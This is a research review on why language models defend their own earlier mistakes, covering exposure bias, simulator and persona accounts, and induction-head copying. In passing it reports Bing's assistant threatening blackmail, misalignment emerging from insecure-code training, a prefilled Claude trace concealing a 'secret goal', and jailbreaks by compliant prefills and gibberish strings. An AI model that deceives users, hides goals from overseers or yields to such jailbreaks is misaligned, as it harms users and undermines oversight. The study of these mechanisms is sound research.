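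To see where in this range a real model falls, Arora and colleagues had the smallest version of GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from their first 50 tokens, up to a length of 512 tokens. A second GPT-2, trained further on the same collection of articles, stood in for the human writer. They measured the error at each token as the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, averaged using the second model's probabilities. Accumulated error grew faster than linearly with length, at a rate they describe as nearly quadratic.

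The excess error depended on how the program chose each token. Compared with a model whose errors did not accumulate, it was 70% with beam search, 61% with greedy decoding, 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% with sampling at a raised temperature. About 90% of the four-token sequences in the greedily decoded text were repeats, compared with 3% in human writing. One continuation, about a blockade of Savannah, was mostly one sentence repeated.

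These figures are far below the worst case. For a text of several hundred tokens, the upper bound is several hundred times the minimum error, but the highest value in the study was only 1.7 times the minimum. The curve bends upward so gently that it looks more like the middle column of the table above than the last one.

The ratios in the two studies measure nearly the same thing, how much worse a model predicts after its own text than after human text, but the difference is at most 3% in one study and 25% to 70% in the other. Several differences in method could explain this gap. Arora and colleagues let the model write for much longer, and their error measure has no upper limit, so a few very bad predictions can dominate it. The model they used in place of a human writer had also been trained on the articles that supplied the prompts, while the model they tested had not. Part of the accumulated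 error may therefore be a drift from the style of Wikipedia to that of the wider web.

Greedy decoding produces text that people would rarely write and that sampling from the model would rarely generate, so bad results after such text don't show that teacher forcing taught the wrong probabilities. Arora and colleagues reply that the average error on human prefixes is the same for every decoding method, so the differences between methods must come from accumulated errors. That is correct, but it makes the decoding method as much a cause as the training.

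Their study explains why the usual test of a language model can miss the problem. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, so the model never has to continue its own. In their data, perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error on human prefixes, but only 0.40 with the error per token in the model's own generations.

Exposure bias is easier to see in audio than in text. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from recordings by predicting tokens that stand for short stretches of clean sound. In one system, the word error rate of the output was 18.3% when the model received the true earlier tokens and 37.5% when it had to use its own. They attribute the size of the gap partly to the need to predict several tokens at each moment, any of which may be wrong. They trained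 on at most a hundred hours of speech, and they note that text models seem to suffer much less. The errors made the speech harder to understand, as one would expect if they disrupted the model's later predictions, rather than making it consistent with the first error.

### Whether error must grow with length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines whether next-token training has to produce accumulating errors, and finds that the quadratic result depends on how one scores the learner during training. The older analysis counts wrong actions. With that score, a longer recording does not give a more accurate estimate of the error rate, because the steps within a recording depend on one another. The analysis then multiplies the error rate by the length of the task and by the total reward at stake, which is itself proportional to length if every step counts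 equally.

Language models train on log loss, −log p for each token, and these losses add up to the loss for the whole document. Foster and colleagues could therefore analyse whole sequences without first estimating the error at each step. They proved that the number of recordings of the expert a learner requires need not depend on sequence length, provided that the total reward has a fixed range, the set of possible models contains the expert, and that set is not too complex. The last condition is easier to meet when the model uses the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does. In their simplified experiments on text generation, performance was largely independent of length, though they describe those results as more nuanced than the theory.

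Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, set out what this means for text. Let n be the number of training documents, Π the set of models that training chooses from, and δ a small allowance for bad luck in the sample. If Π contains the true distribution of human text, then with probability at least 1 − δ

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

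where D is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, here taken over whole documents. The length of the documents appears nowhere in the formula. For any quality that one can score between 0 and 1, the average for the model's documents falls short of the human average by at most D. Under this condition, more data makes long outputs as good as short ones, even though the model never trained on a prefix of its own.

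The condition is strong, and no finite network can represent the distribution of all the text on the internet. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that without it, next-token training can fail in the way earlier researchers feared. Even if some model in Π is within squared distance ε² of the true distribution, training may select one whose squared distance grows in proportion to ε² times the length. If ε² is 0.0001, that squared distance could be on the order of 0.1 after 1,000 tokens.

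They also proved that this growth, which they call the next-token prediction barrier, can occur with every training objective that sums a loss over tokens. A different statistical method would avoid the growth but requires too much computation. For a simplified class of models, they showed under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length.

This condition may fail for questions about primes. People who write that a number is prime have usually checked or looked it up, which a transformer can't do before writing the first word of its answer. This would explain why GPT-4 got so many first words wrong, but not why it went on to offer factors instead of taking back the answer.

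### A predictor with no exposure bias

He and colleagues observe that minimising the average penalty under teacher forcing is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between distributions, from the distribution of human documents to the distribution of documents the model would write by sampling. The objective therefore concerns the model's own output, even though people wrote every prefix used in training. If the divergence reaches zero, the two distributions are identical, so each prefix is as common in use as it was in training and there is no mismatch to cause exposure bias.

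Such a predictor would still favor consistency, because it would continue a false claim as the claim's author would. In the worked example of careful and mistaken authors, it would follow one false claim with another 74.5% of the time. This is the main reason to doubt that exposure bias is the whole explanation for the preference for consistency, or even a necessary part of it.

Suppose a model in the same example makes a false first claim 20% of the time, perhaps because it can't check the claim before writing it, but predicts perfectly from then on. The second claim is false 74.5% of the time after a false first claim and 1.5% of the time after a true one, so about 16% of second claims are false (0.20 × 74.5% + 0.80 × 1.5%). That is about three times the 5% in the corpus, even though the model made no prediction errors after the first claim. The share is the same for all later claims, because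 the claims in the example are independent once the author is fixed.

In this example, early mistakes do extra damage, but the damage per claim does not increase with length. He et al. also found no increase with length, though they measured fluency rather than truth. On this view, snowballing requires only a bad first guess and a model that accurately predicts how people continue after such a statement. Better prediction after false claims would not remove it, because the predictions there are already right.

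In the compounding bound, an error is a departure from what the expert would do in the same situation. For a language model, the expert is whoever writes such text, so a model that defends its false claim as often as people do is imitating them correctly and adds nothing to ε. Defending the claim counts as an error only when the model does it more often than people would. The bound therefore can't determine whether a model should retract a claim until someone has measured how often human writers do.

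He and colleagues also offer a reason to expect little exposure bias in practice. They invented a language with two letters, in which all two-letter sentences are equally common, and a model that begins 90% of its sentences with A but predicts badly after A. By their measure, the model's predictions were 1.8 times as far from the truth after its own first letters as after real ones. But they argue that training is unlikely to produce such a model. If a model predicts better after B, then B probably appeared more often in its training data, so the model should also begin more sentences with B. In general, a model trained this way should most often write the kinds of text it has learned to continue well.

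Snowballing might be an exception, because a model can favour a wrong answer that hardly ever appears in its training text. A base model could learn from questions about other numbers that "No" is a common reply to "Is this number prime?" and then give that reply for 9677, which is prime. A careful writer would never make that mistake, so the resulting prefix is rare for that number, though its form is common.

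### Falling back on the nearest text

Exposure bias alone predicts only that text will get worse after an unusual prefix. The text might become repetitive, as in GPT-2's greedy continuations, drift to another subject, or turn into nonsense. GPT-4's reply about 9677 did none of these. Instead, it made an error that supported its opening word. To predict this, the exposure-bias account needs a further assumption about what a model does after an unfamiliar prefix.

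The best reply is that errors put a model in contexts where its training gives it little specific guidance, so it relies on the most general regularity it has learned, that a text agrees with the words just before it. Bengio and colleagues make the first half of this argument when they describe states that the network never reached in training. The second half is also plausible. A model may be able to use a specific fact, such as that 13 does not divide 9677, only after a familiar kind of question, but it could apply the habit of agreeing with nearby text after any prefix. This would explain why GPT-4 rejected 13 as a factor in a new session but relied on it in its own answer.

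Some of the experiments are consistent with this explanation. When He and colleagues gave their model a prefix of 120 random words ending with "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person", it continued with a passable sentence set in a place called New Canterbury City. The model had not been trained on prefixes like this one, and it reused the nearest usable word. The repeated sentence about the blockade may be a more extreme case of the same behavior, in which the most probable continuation of a sentence is the same sentence again.

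However, agreement with the preceding text is a safe fallback only because the documents in the training corpus are coherent, which is the starting point of the author account. If neighbouring sentences in the corpus contradicted each other half the time, a model trained on it would have no reason to fall back on agreement. The reply therefore turns the exposure-bias account into a claim about when a model relies on what it learned from coherent text instead of on more specific knowledge. Both accounts then trace the habit of agreement to coherent training text, and they differ on whether an unusual prefix is needed to bring it out.

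Several observations suggest that unfamiliar prefixes don't cause consistency pressure. A false sentence in good English is a much milder disturbance than any that He and colleagues tested, and their model lost only about 10% of its quality score when 30% of the prefix was random. Consistency pressure also applies to true claims, which are the most ordinary kind of prefix. And if unfamiliar prefixes were the cause, the pressure should weaken as models improve, since a better model's text more closely resembles its training text. Chakrabarti's Qwen3 results suggest the opposite, although model size may matter for other reasons.

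Armstrong's method of inserting a Yes or a No offers a cleaner test. Many people say that chess is a sport and many say that it isn't, so neither answer is unfamiliar to a model. If the inserted answer affects the next one, something other than unfamiliarity must be the cause. Researchers could extend the test to false claims by inserting some that are common in web text and some that almost nobody has made, and checking that the model rejects both kinds when asked separately. If unfamiliarity causes the defence, models should defend the strange claims more firmly than the common ones. On the author account, they should defend the common ones at least as firmly, because the corpus contains many people who believe them and argue for them. Researchers would have to allow for documents that quote a misconception to correct it, since these teach a model to continue with the correction.

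## Simulator and persona accounts

Many texts contain speakers other than their author, though the author and exposure-bias accounts both treat a text as the work of one writer. A novelist can put a liar and an honest detective in the same scene, and a model has to continue their lines differently to predict the novel well. The persona account applies this idea to chat assistants by treating their replies as a character's lines.

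### The network and its characters

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer can turn a base model into an assistant without post-training. Before the conversation, the developer inserts hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. A program then adds the user's messages and has the model continue after each one. The most likely continuation is a reply that someone who fits the description might give.

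The conversation adds to that description and can override it. In early 2023, the assistant in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on a version of GPT-4, threatened users with blackmail and said it was in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to stock characters in the training text, such as the rejected lover, who becomes a likely speaker once a conversation resembles a love triangle.

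"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls the base model, together with the sampling program and the user interface, the simulator, and calls the characters it produces simulacra. The paper credits the idea to "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus posted on LessWrong in 2022. On this account, only the characters can appear to have beliefs and goals. The simulator can produce characters who disagree with one another, and none of them is its true voice.

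The simulator view makes GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 somewhat less strange. A single speaker who both asserted and rejected the factor 13 would be confused or lying. On this view, the two sessions are separate texts that share only the network, and each has its own speaker, one of whom is wrong about 9677.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre. They warn that comparing it to an actor can mislead, because an actor studies a part in advance. At any moment, many characters fit the text so far, and each new token makes some of them less likely.

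### Twenty questions

Shanahan and colleagues' main example is the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. When a person asks a chat assistant to think of an object, the preceding text does not contain one. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the assistant makes up each answer to fit the answers before it, so the set of possible objects shrinks as the game goes on. If the person gives up, the assistant names an object from the set that remains. If the person then regenerates that reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well, whereas a player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time.

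An assistant can answer consistently in a guessing game without choosing an object in advance. Suppose the object must be a cat, a dog, a parrot or a car, and people pick each equally often. Asked whether the object is alive, an ideal predictor says yes with probability 3/4. If it says yes and is then asked whether the object has fur, it says yes with probability 2/3, because the parrot is still possible. After a second yes, it names the cat with probability 1/2. The game therefore ends this way with probability 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, the same as the probability that a person would have picked the cat at the start. The transcript of a single game therefore cannot show whether the player chose an object in advance.

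If regenerating the reply produces different objects, the text had not settled which object it was. Getting the same object every time is less informative, because it might mean only that one object is by far the likeliest. Shanahan and colleagues add that an assistant could easily fix its choice by writing the object down in a hidden note. Many current assistants do write private reasoning before they reply, but such a note constrains their later replies only because it has become part of the prefix.

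*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web application that uses a shortened version of twenty questions to teach students that a language model does not look up its answers in a database. The paper compares the game to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version", in which the players secretly agree not to choose a word and each answer only has to fit the previous ones.

GPT-4's opening "No" works like an answer in this game. It restricts what can follow to replies in which 9677 has factors, although the model has not yet chosen any. In twenty questions, some object usually fits all the answers. No pair of factors fits here because 9677 is prime, but the reply still needs a pair, so the model supplies one that looks right. Researchers could check whether the "No" also determines the factors by keeping it and generating the rest many times. If the factors varied, the opening word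 would have fixed only the kind of claim that followed.

Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to distinguish between kinds of false statements. An assistant that is making things up will give widely varying answers. One that plays an honest character with outdated information will give much the same answer each time. For example, a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup would name France, the 2018 winner, as champions. A deceptive character may be just as consistent with any one listener but will change its story for another. In their example, a car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age.

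Snowballed errors do not fit this scheme well. Raising the temperature barely lowered GPT-4's error rate, so its wrong answers seem to have been fairly stable, like those of an honest character with bad information. Yet GPT-4 rejected many of the same claims in a new session, and under this scheme a story that changes with the context suggests deception. But nothing in the questions prompted GPT-4 to play a deceiver, and the listener had not changed. The opening "No" was enough to change the story, so a claim that varies between contexts is weak evidence of a deceptive character.

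### The persona selection model

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and say it is unclear how post-training affects their account. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the account to post-trained assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. They also claim that post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with that character.

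Marks and colleagues say the ideas are not new and credit Andreas, Janus and Shanahan, among others. Their contribution is mostly a way to predict what training will do. For a training example with input x and output y, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, because training favours the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted y.

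The main evidence for these accounts is that training on one narrow habit can change behaviour elsewhere. A model trained to use archaic bird names may answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, stating for example that the United States has 38 states. A model trained to write insecure code without being asked sometimes expresses a wish to harm people or take over the world, but this effect disappears if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, but someone who writes it on request is following instructions, while someone who slips it in unasked may be malicious.

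Other evidence comes from how models continue text that someone else began. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants. They prefilled the start of its private reasoning with a reminder to be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and stopped before naming the goal. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. It then reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it raised the subject, and gave the user an ordinary answer about being helpful.

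Making paperclips is a standard example of a dangerous AI's goal in stories and essays about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that particular goal, so they infer that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining text. The example is weak evidence about whether Claude has secret goals, because the prefilled words already asserted one. It is more like the false factorisation, where the model also invented something that did not exist to fit the preceding text, then kept the rest of its reply consistent with the invention. But Marks and colleagues show only one completion, and an ideal predictor of authors would also have continued as someone with a secret goal.

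The same mechanism can explain why prefilling a model's response with a compliant opening gets it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues describe this as a case of assistants trying hard to stay consistent. In their view, a character who has just agreed to help will probably go on to help.

Which character speaks also depends on the format of the text, and the Assistant is the likely speaker only when the prefix looks like a conversation with the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation markers, the model continued the text as though the request were a line in a programming notebook, and produced the code that usually surrounds such a line instead of a poem.

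### What a character adds to an inferred author

In the author account, the mix of likely writers starts as it is in the corpus and changes as the text goes on. In the persona selection model, post-training changes this mix before the conversation begins, making a careful and honest speaker much more likely. The table uses the earlier example, in which careful speakers make false claims 1% of the time and mistaken speakers 90% of the time, to compare a 5% starting share of mistaken speakers with a 0.1% share.

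| False claims so far | Next claim false, 5% mistaken at the start | Next claim false, 0.1% mistaken at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| One | 74.5% | 8.4% |
| Two | 89.8% | 80.2% |
| Three | 90.0% | 89.9% |

With the smaller share, one false claim has much less effect, but after a second the result is almost the same as with the larger share. Post-training of this kind delays the change of speaker but does not prevent it. The example also assumes that the claims are independent and that the model can recognize each one as false, so the change happens faster than it would in practice.

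*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such a starting expectation. Researchers had a post-trained model write text in another role, then measured how improbable each token was when the model predicted that text in the Assistant role. The text was at first far more surprising than a matched baseline, and became less surprising only as the model accumulated enough evidence to move away from the Assistant.

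The persona account also differs from the author account in what it expects to stay constant, which is a character's traits and not its claims. An honest expert who notices a slip corrects it, and the correction is in character. A vain expert defends the slip, which is also in character. The author account derives the rate of retraction from how often authors of the corpus retract things in print. If post-training makes an honest expert the expected speaker, the Assistant could retract far more often than that. (Character training, which tries to instil such traits directly, is one of the proposed fixes.)

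GPT-4 defended its false factors even though its developers presumably wanted an honest and knowledgeable Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss a case that helps to explain this, in which a character in a story states that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may share the mistake, or may have some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. Only the last possibility would count against Marks and colleagues' model. GPT-4 could reject the factor 13, so its network was more like an author who knows better but is writing a character who sincerely believes that 9677 is composite. However honest that character is, it would not retract the claim, because it hasn't noticed a mistake.

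### Whether errors spread to unrelated questions

If a model infers from a wrong answer about a prime number that the speaker is careless or deceptive, its answers about geography should get worse too. They should not get worse if the model only keeps its statements consistent with nearby text, so testing its geography after the error helps distinguish the two explanations.

The clearest results come from training experiments. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers used GPT-4o to write 6,000 user queries in each of several domains, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong replies. Training GPT-4o on the wrong replies in a single domain made it behave badly across a broad set of test questions. Marks and colleagues cite the study's finding that this change involved an internal feature that was also active on quotations from morally questionable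 characters in pretraining text.

Truthfulness can spread in the same way. Joshi and colleagues found that training a model to give true answers on some topics made it more truthful on topics that shared no facts with them. A few examples were enough, which fits their idea that training selects an existing truthful persona. As a check, they trained models on questions that have no common false answer on the internet, so a correct answer reveals little about whether the speaker is truthful. These models were no more truthful than models without this training, and sometimes less.

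These studies changed the network's parameters, whereas a wrong answer in a conversation changes only the prefix. The closest result for a prefix comes from Lin and colleagues, who found that a prompt full of conspiracy theories made models less truthful about other subjects. But that prompt was much longer and stranger than one arithmetic mistake.

Ordinary conversation seems to have much less effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, answered 99.0% of general factual questions correctly with no earlier conversation. Its accuracy was 95.0% after a conversation about consciousness, and also after one about chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions. The chakra conversation had a much larger effect on questions about the model's own identity, where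 accuracy fell from 90.0% to 63.3%, though these percentages would fit a set of only 30 questions. An "opposite day" prompt, which sets up a game of saying the reverse of what is true, cut accuracy on general facts to 11.8%. Gemma can evidently write a speaker who is wrong about most things, but the two conversations did not lead it to infer one.

The effect of earlier text also seems to depend on the subject. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. The model sometimes showed the behaviour under study in one conversation but not in another when asked the same question. Such differences were generally more common when the conversations kept to one topic. This is some evidence that earlier text affects answers to related questions more, whereas a change of speaker alone should affect all answers about equally.

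*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models in dialogues of 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth. Even when the questions never became harder, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% when a verified summary replaced it. The summary leaves out the model's mistakes, so the improvement could mean that those mistakes had lowered accuracy. But the summary is also much shorter than the history, and a long input might lower accuracy even if every earlier answer in it were right.

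A cleaner experiment would put one false answer in the Assistant's earlier turn and then ask about an unrelated subject. The model should be able to reject the false answer when asked about it separately, since otherwise the answer would give it no evidence about the speaker. For comparison, the same conversation could contain a true answer, or the same false answer after a user had asked for an example of a common mistake. A requested falsehood is no sign of a bad speaker, just as requested insecure code is no sign of malice. If errors spread only after the unrequested false answer, the model would be inferring something about the speaker. If they spread equally after both false answers, it would probably be continuing a pattern of wrong answers. The 8.4% in the table above suggests that the effect of a single error may be small, so the experiment would need many questions or several errors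 in a row.

### Mistakes that no person would make

Marks and colleagues discuss what they call complicating evidence, behaviour that does not look like any human character. Assistants with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and some have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limits. Similarly, a writer who plays chess badly cannot write out a grandmaster's games, however clearly he imagines the grandmaster.

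Marks and colleagues give an example of self-contradiction that resembles the case of 9677 but ends the opposite way. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, but its reply began with "No" and called the statement incorrect, then called it correct and apologised. Marks and colleagues think the model has a strong bias toward answering "No" to simple yes/no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because it treats them as trick questions. They suggest that it was trying and failing to combine the expectation that the Assistant answers "No" to such questions with the expectation that the Assistant is knowledgeable.

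The model started with a false No, as GPT-4 did, but took it back in the next sentence. The difference may be that the private reasoning in its prefix already contained the correct answer, and that 3 + 5 = 8 is obvious. The honest expert would notice this slip at once, so the example fits the persona account's prediction about retraction fairly well. Marks and colleagues nevertheless list it as a difficulty because people seldom reverse themselves on such simple questions.

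Automated searches can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. These strings are another difficulty for the persona selection model, because it is hard to see why a character would be more willing to help someone who types nonsense. Marks and colleagues respond that the searches look for strings that make the model's reply open with agreement, and that the model then continues as a speaker who has agreed. They compare the string to something that intoxicates a story's author. Their response explains how the reply continues after the opening words, but the persona selection model does not explain why the string produces those words.

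### Whether the Assistant is the only source of agency

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits fully explain an AI assistant's behavior. One extreme view is the popular "masked shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue its own goals. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system or the laws of physics, running a simulation in which the Assistant has goals but the network has none.

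They place the "router" between these, a simple mechanism that post-training might create for choosing which character speaks. In their example, the model can speak as Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob, who does not know. In the second case, the system misleads the user although neither character lies.

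Snowballing may work in a similar way. After a false "No", the model would continue as a speaker who believes it, so every later sentence would be sincere for that speaker. A search for signs of lying in the network could then find nothing, even though the same network rejects the claim in other contexts. This requires no special mechanism for choosing characters, because ordinary prediction already makes some speakers more likely than others.

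One experiment counts against the pure form of the operating-system view. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin flip: a simple probability problem for heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water for tails. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1% of the time. The result held across many variants with other tasks, while the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences thus affected text in the user's message. A defender of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to other speakers, and a defender of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired the preferences. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle the question.

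### Two objections

The persona account risks being able to explain any result. A supporter can say that an assistant is playing a stubborn character if it defends a false claim and an honest one if it retracts the claim. The training results raise the same problem. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a supporter could have predicted that training on such code would leave a model well-meaning. In the study of wrong advice, subtly wrong replies led to slightly more bad behaviour than obviously wrong ones. A supporter could explain this by saying that a subtle falsehood is a better sign of a deceiver, but could have explained the opposite result by saying that only a malicious person would tell someone never to see a doctor.

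A partial reply is that the account predicts changes from a starting point. Suppose that 1% of programmers are malicious, 49% careless and 50% careful, and that they write a particular kind of insecure code 90%, 30% and 1% of the time, respectively. Of those who write it, about 91% are careless and only 5.6% malicious. But the malicious share has risen more than fivefold, so the account predicts some increase in malicious behaviour. By the same reasoning, a false claim should mostly suggest a careless speaker, and further honest mistakes should be more common afterwards than lies.

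The reply works only if somebody estimates such proportions before seeing the result, and most of the studies that Marks and colleagues cite came before any such estimate. They concede that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their account, and they list new predictions as future work. The account is easiest to refute when it links separate behaviours. If an assistant defends a false claim because the model has inferred that the speaker is careless, the assistant should also be less accurate elsewhere, and a sentence that excuses the claim should prevent both effects.

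Another objection is that reinforcement learning might produce behaviour that no character in the corpus shows. Networks trained from random parameters, without human games, have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, so reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without imitating characters. An assistant could in principle learn to defend its claims because graders reward confident replies, rather than by imitating a stubborn character.

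Marks and colleagues reply that a language model already has characters available when post-training begins, and that adjusting one is simpler than building a new source of goals. They add that developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful person could show. They compare this to evolution, which adapted one pattern of forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. They also consider the view that post-training mainly brings out abilities the base model already had, but the evidence for this is mixed. One study found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining text, while another found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new skills.

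Marks and colleagues expect the reply to weaken if post-training keeps growing, although they did not find their model less useful over 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They also accept that post-training adds something new. Earlier studies found internal features that exist only in post-trained models, and in one study these made up less than 1% of the total. These features often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions and responses to false information. Marks and colleagues do not know whether they extend the Assistant's character or belong to something the model learned from scratch.

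## How an earlier answer reaches a later one inside the network

The three accounts describe what a model learns to predict, but not how an early word changes the probabilities of later ones. Part of the mechanism is copying, which is much simpler than inferring an author or continuing a character.

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token in the prefix and updates the list layer by layer. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and Llama-3-8B has about a thousand of them. An earlier "No" can affect a later word only through these heads.

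### Copying

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of attention heads that work together across two layers. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second uses this record to find an earlier place where the current token appeared, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", these induction heads favour "sat on the mat". The rule doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, and Olsson and colleagues identified the heads using repeated sequences of random tokens.

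*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads formed early, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads greatly reduced that ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) added some causal evidence for a larger model by disabling induction heads in Llama-3-8B, which made it worse at continuing patterns.

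Copying can also preserve the meaning of a passage while changing its words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second set of heads that copy whole words as units of meaning and also help with translation. When the researchers disabled the 32 heads that did most to copy single tokens and prompted Llama-2-7B to copy a sentence, the model paraphrased it. Llama-3-8B, prompted to copy a Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. A model can therefore restate an earlier claim in new words by copying alone, whether or not the claim is true.

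### Repetition that reinforces itself

Repeating a sentence makes a language model more likely to repeat it again. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the input of a transformer with 750 million parameters. After a single earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the sentence's tokens became more probable. The probabilities kept rising with further repetition until they levelled off, even for sentences of random tokens. Immediate repeats of a whole sentence make up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia text that the model trained on.

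With repetition, a sentence's probability rose fastest if the model had already assigned it a high probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeat what it has just written, even without identifying the text as its own.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, found the same effect in models with up to 65 billion parameters. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A", LLaMA-7B's probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating just two tokens together produced the effect, even with random tokens around them. Yan and colleagues attribute the effect to the training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again.

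This explanation is close to the author account, because copying improves prediction only if documents keep to their subject. The loops are harder to explain that way, since an ideal predictor would hardly ever write the same sentence five times in a row. They fit the exposure-bias account better, if a model falls back on a general habit when the text is unfamiliar. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites earlier work in which models repeated themselves when they were uncertain what came next, and small models did so more than large ones.

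Repetition can change answers as well as wording. Yan and colleagues put five worked examples from a multiple-choice exam before each test question. With an ordinary mix of answers in the examples, the model got 59.5% of questions right when the correct choice was D and 64.4% when it was another letter. They then rearranged the options so that D was correct in every example. Accuracy rose to 77.2% on questions whose answer was D and fell to 58.1% on the rest. All the examples were correct, so the shift did not come from consistency with an earlier mistake. A person might also begin to favour D after five in a row, so the result does not rule out that the model inferred something about whoever wrote the exam.

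An earlier word can influence a model's later output even when the word makes no claim. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often each model said it in the next 20 seconds. Both models said it more often when it had been inserted more times.

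### How much consistency copying can produce

A rule that repeats answers can look like a set of connected opinions. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, analyses a respondent who repeats the previous answer with probability r and otherwise answers as if the question had come first. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities of a yes to questions A and B when each comes first. If B comes second, the probability of a yes to it is

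r · p_A + (1 − r) · p_B

The answer to B has moved toward the answer to A by r(p_A − p_B), even though this respondent has no view connecting the two.

Kang illustrates order effects in people with a 1997 Gallup poll. When Gallup asked about Bill Clinton first, 50% of respondents called him honest and trustworthy, and when it asked about Al Gore first, 68% said the same of Gore. When each man was asked about second, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore. The rule with r = 0.4 gives 57.2% and 60.8%. The rule fits individual respondents less well, because it implies that 30% would answer differently about the two men, and only about 22% did. Kang also cites evidence that the rule fails for people in general, because it requires order effects to grow with the gap between the two separate ratings, and across surveys they do not.

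Copying alone may explain some of the consistency in language models, for example when several models in *HalluHard* gave a wrong reference in their first turn and repeated it later. But it cannot explain content that is not in the prefix, such as the false factors GPT-4 gave for 9677.

### The effect of a single word

Armstrong's experiment directly tests whether a model merely repeats its last answer. If the model did, a Yes in its earlier turn would make another Yes more likely, whatever the two questions were.

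Armstrong chose 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups such as lawyers and nurses. He wrote six yes/no questions for each group. For foods, the questions were whether the item is a fruit, a vegetable, a nut, healthy, sweet or a snack. Asking every pair of questions about an entity in both orders gives 3,600 ordered pairs. In the main version, he used the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation) to tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. He tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Three were base models and 19 had gone through post-training.

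For each pair, he measured ℓ, the log-odds of Yes on the second question, after an inserted Yes and after an inserted No to the first. He defined the coupling κ as

κ = ℓ(second question | first answer Yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer No)

Coupling (κ) is positive when a Yes to the first question makes a Yes to the second more likely. If a model outputs Yes to the second question 60% of the time after a Yes and 40% of the time after a No, κ is 0.81.

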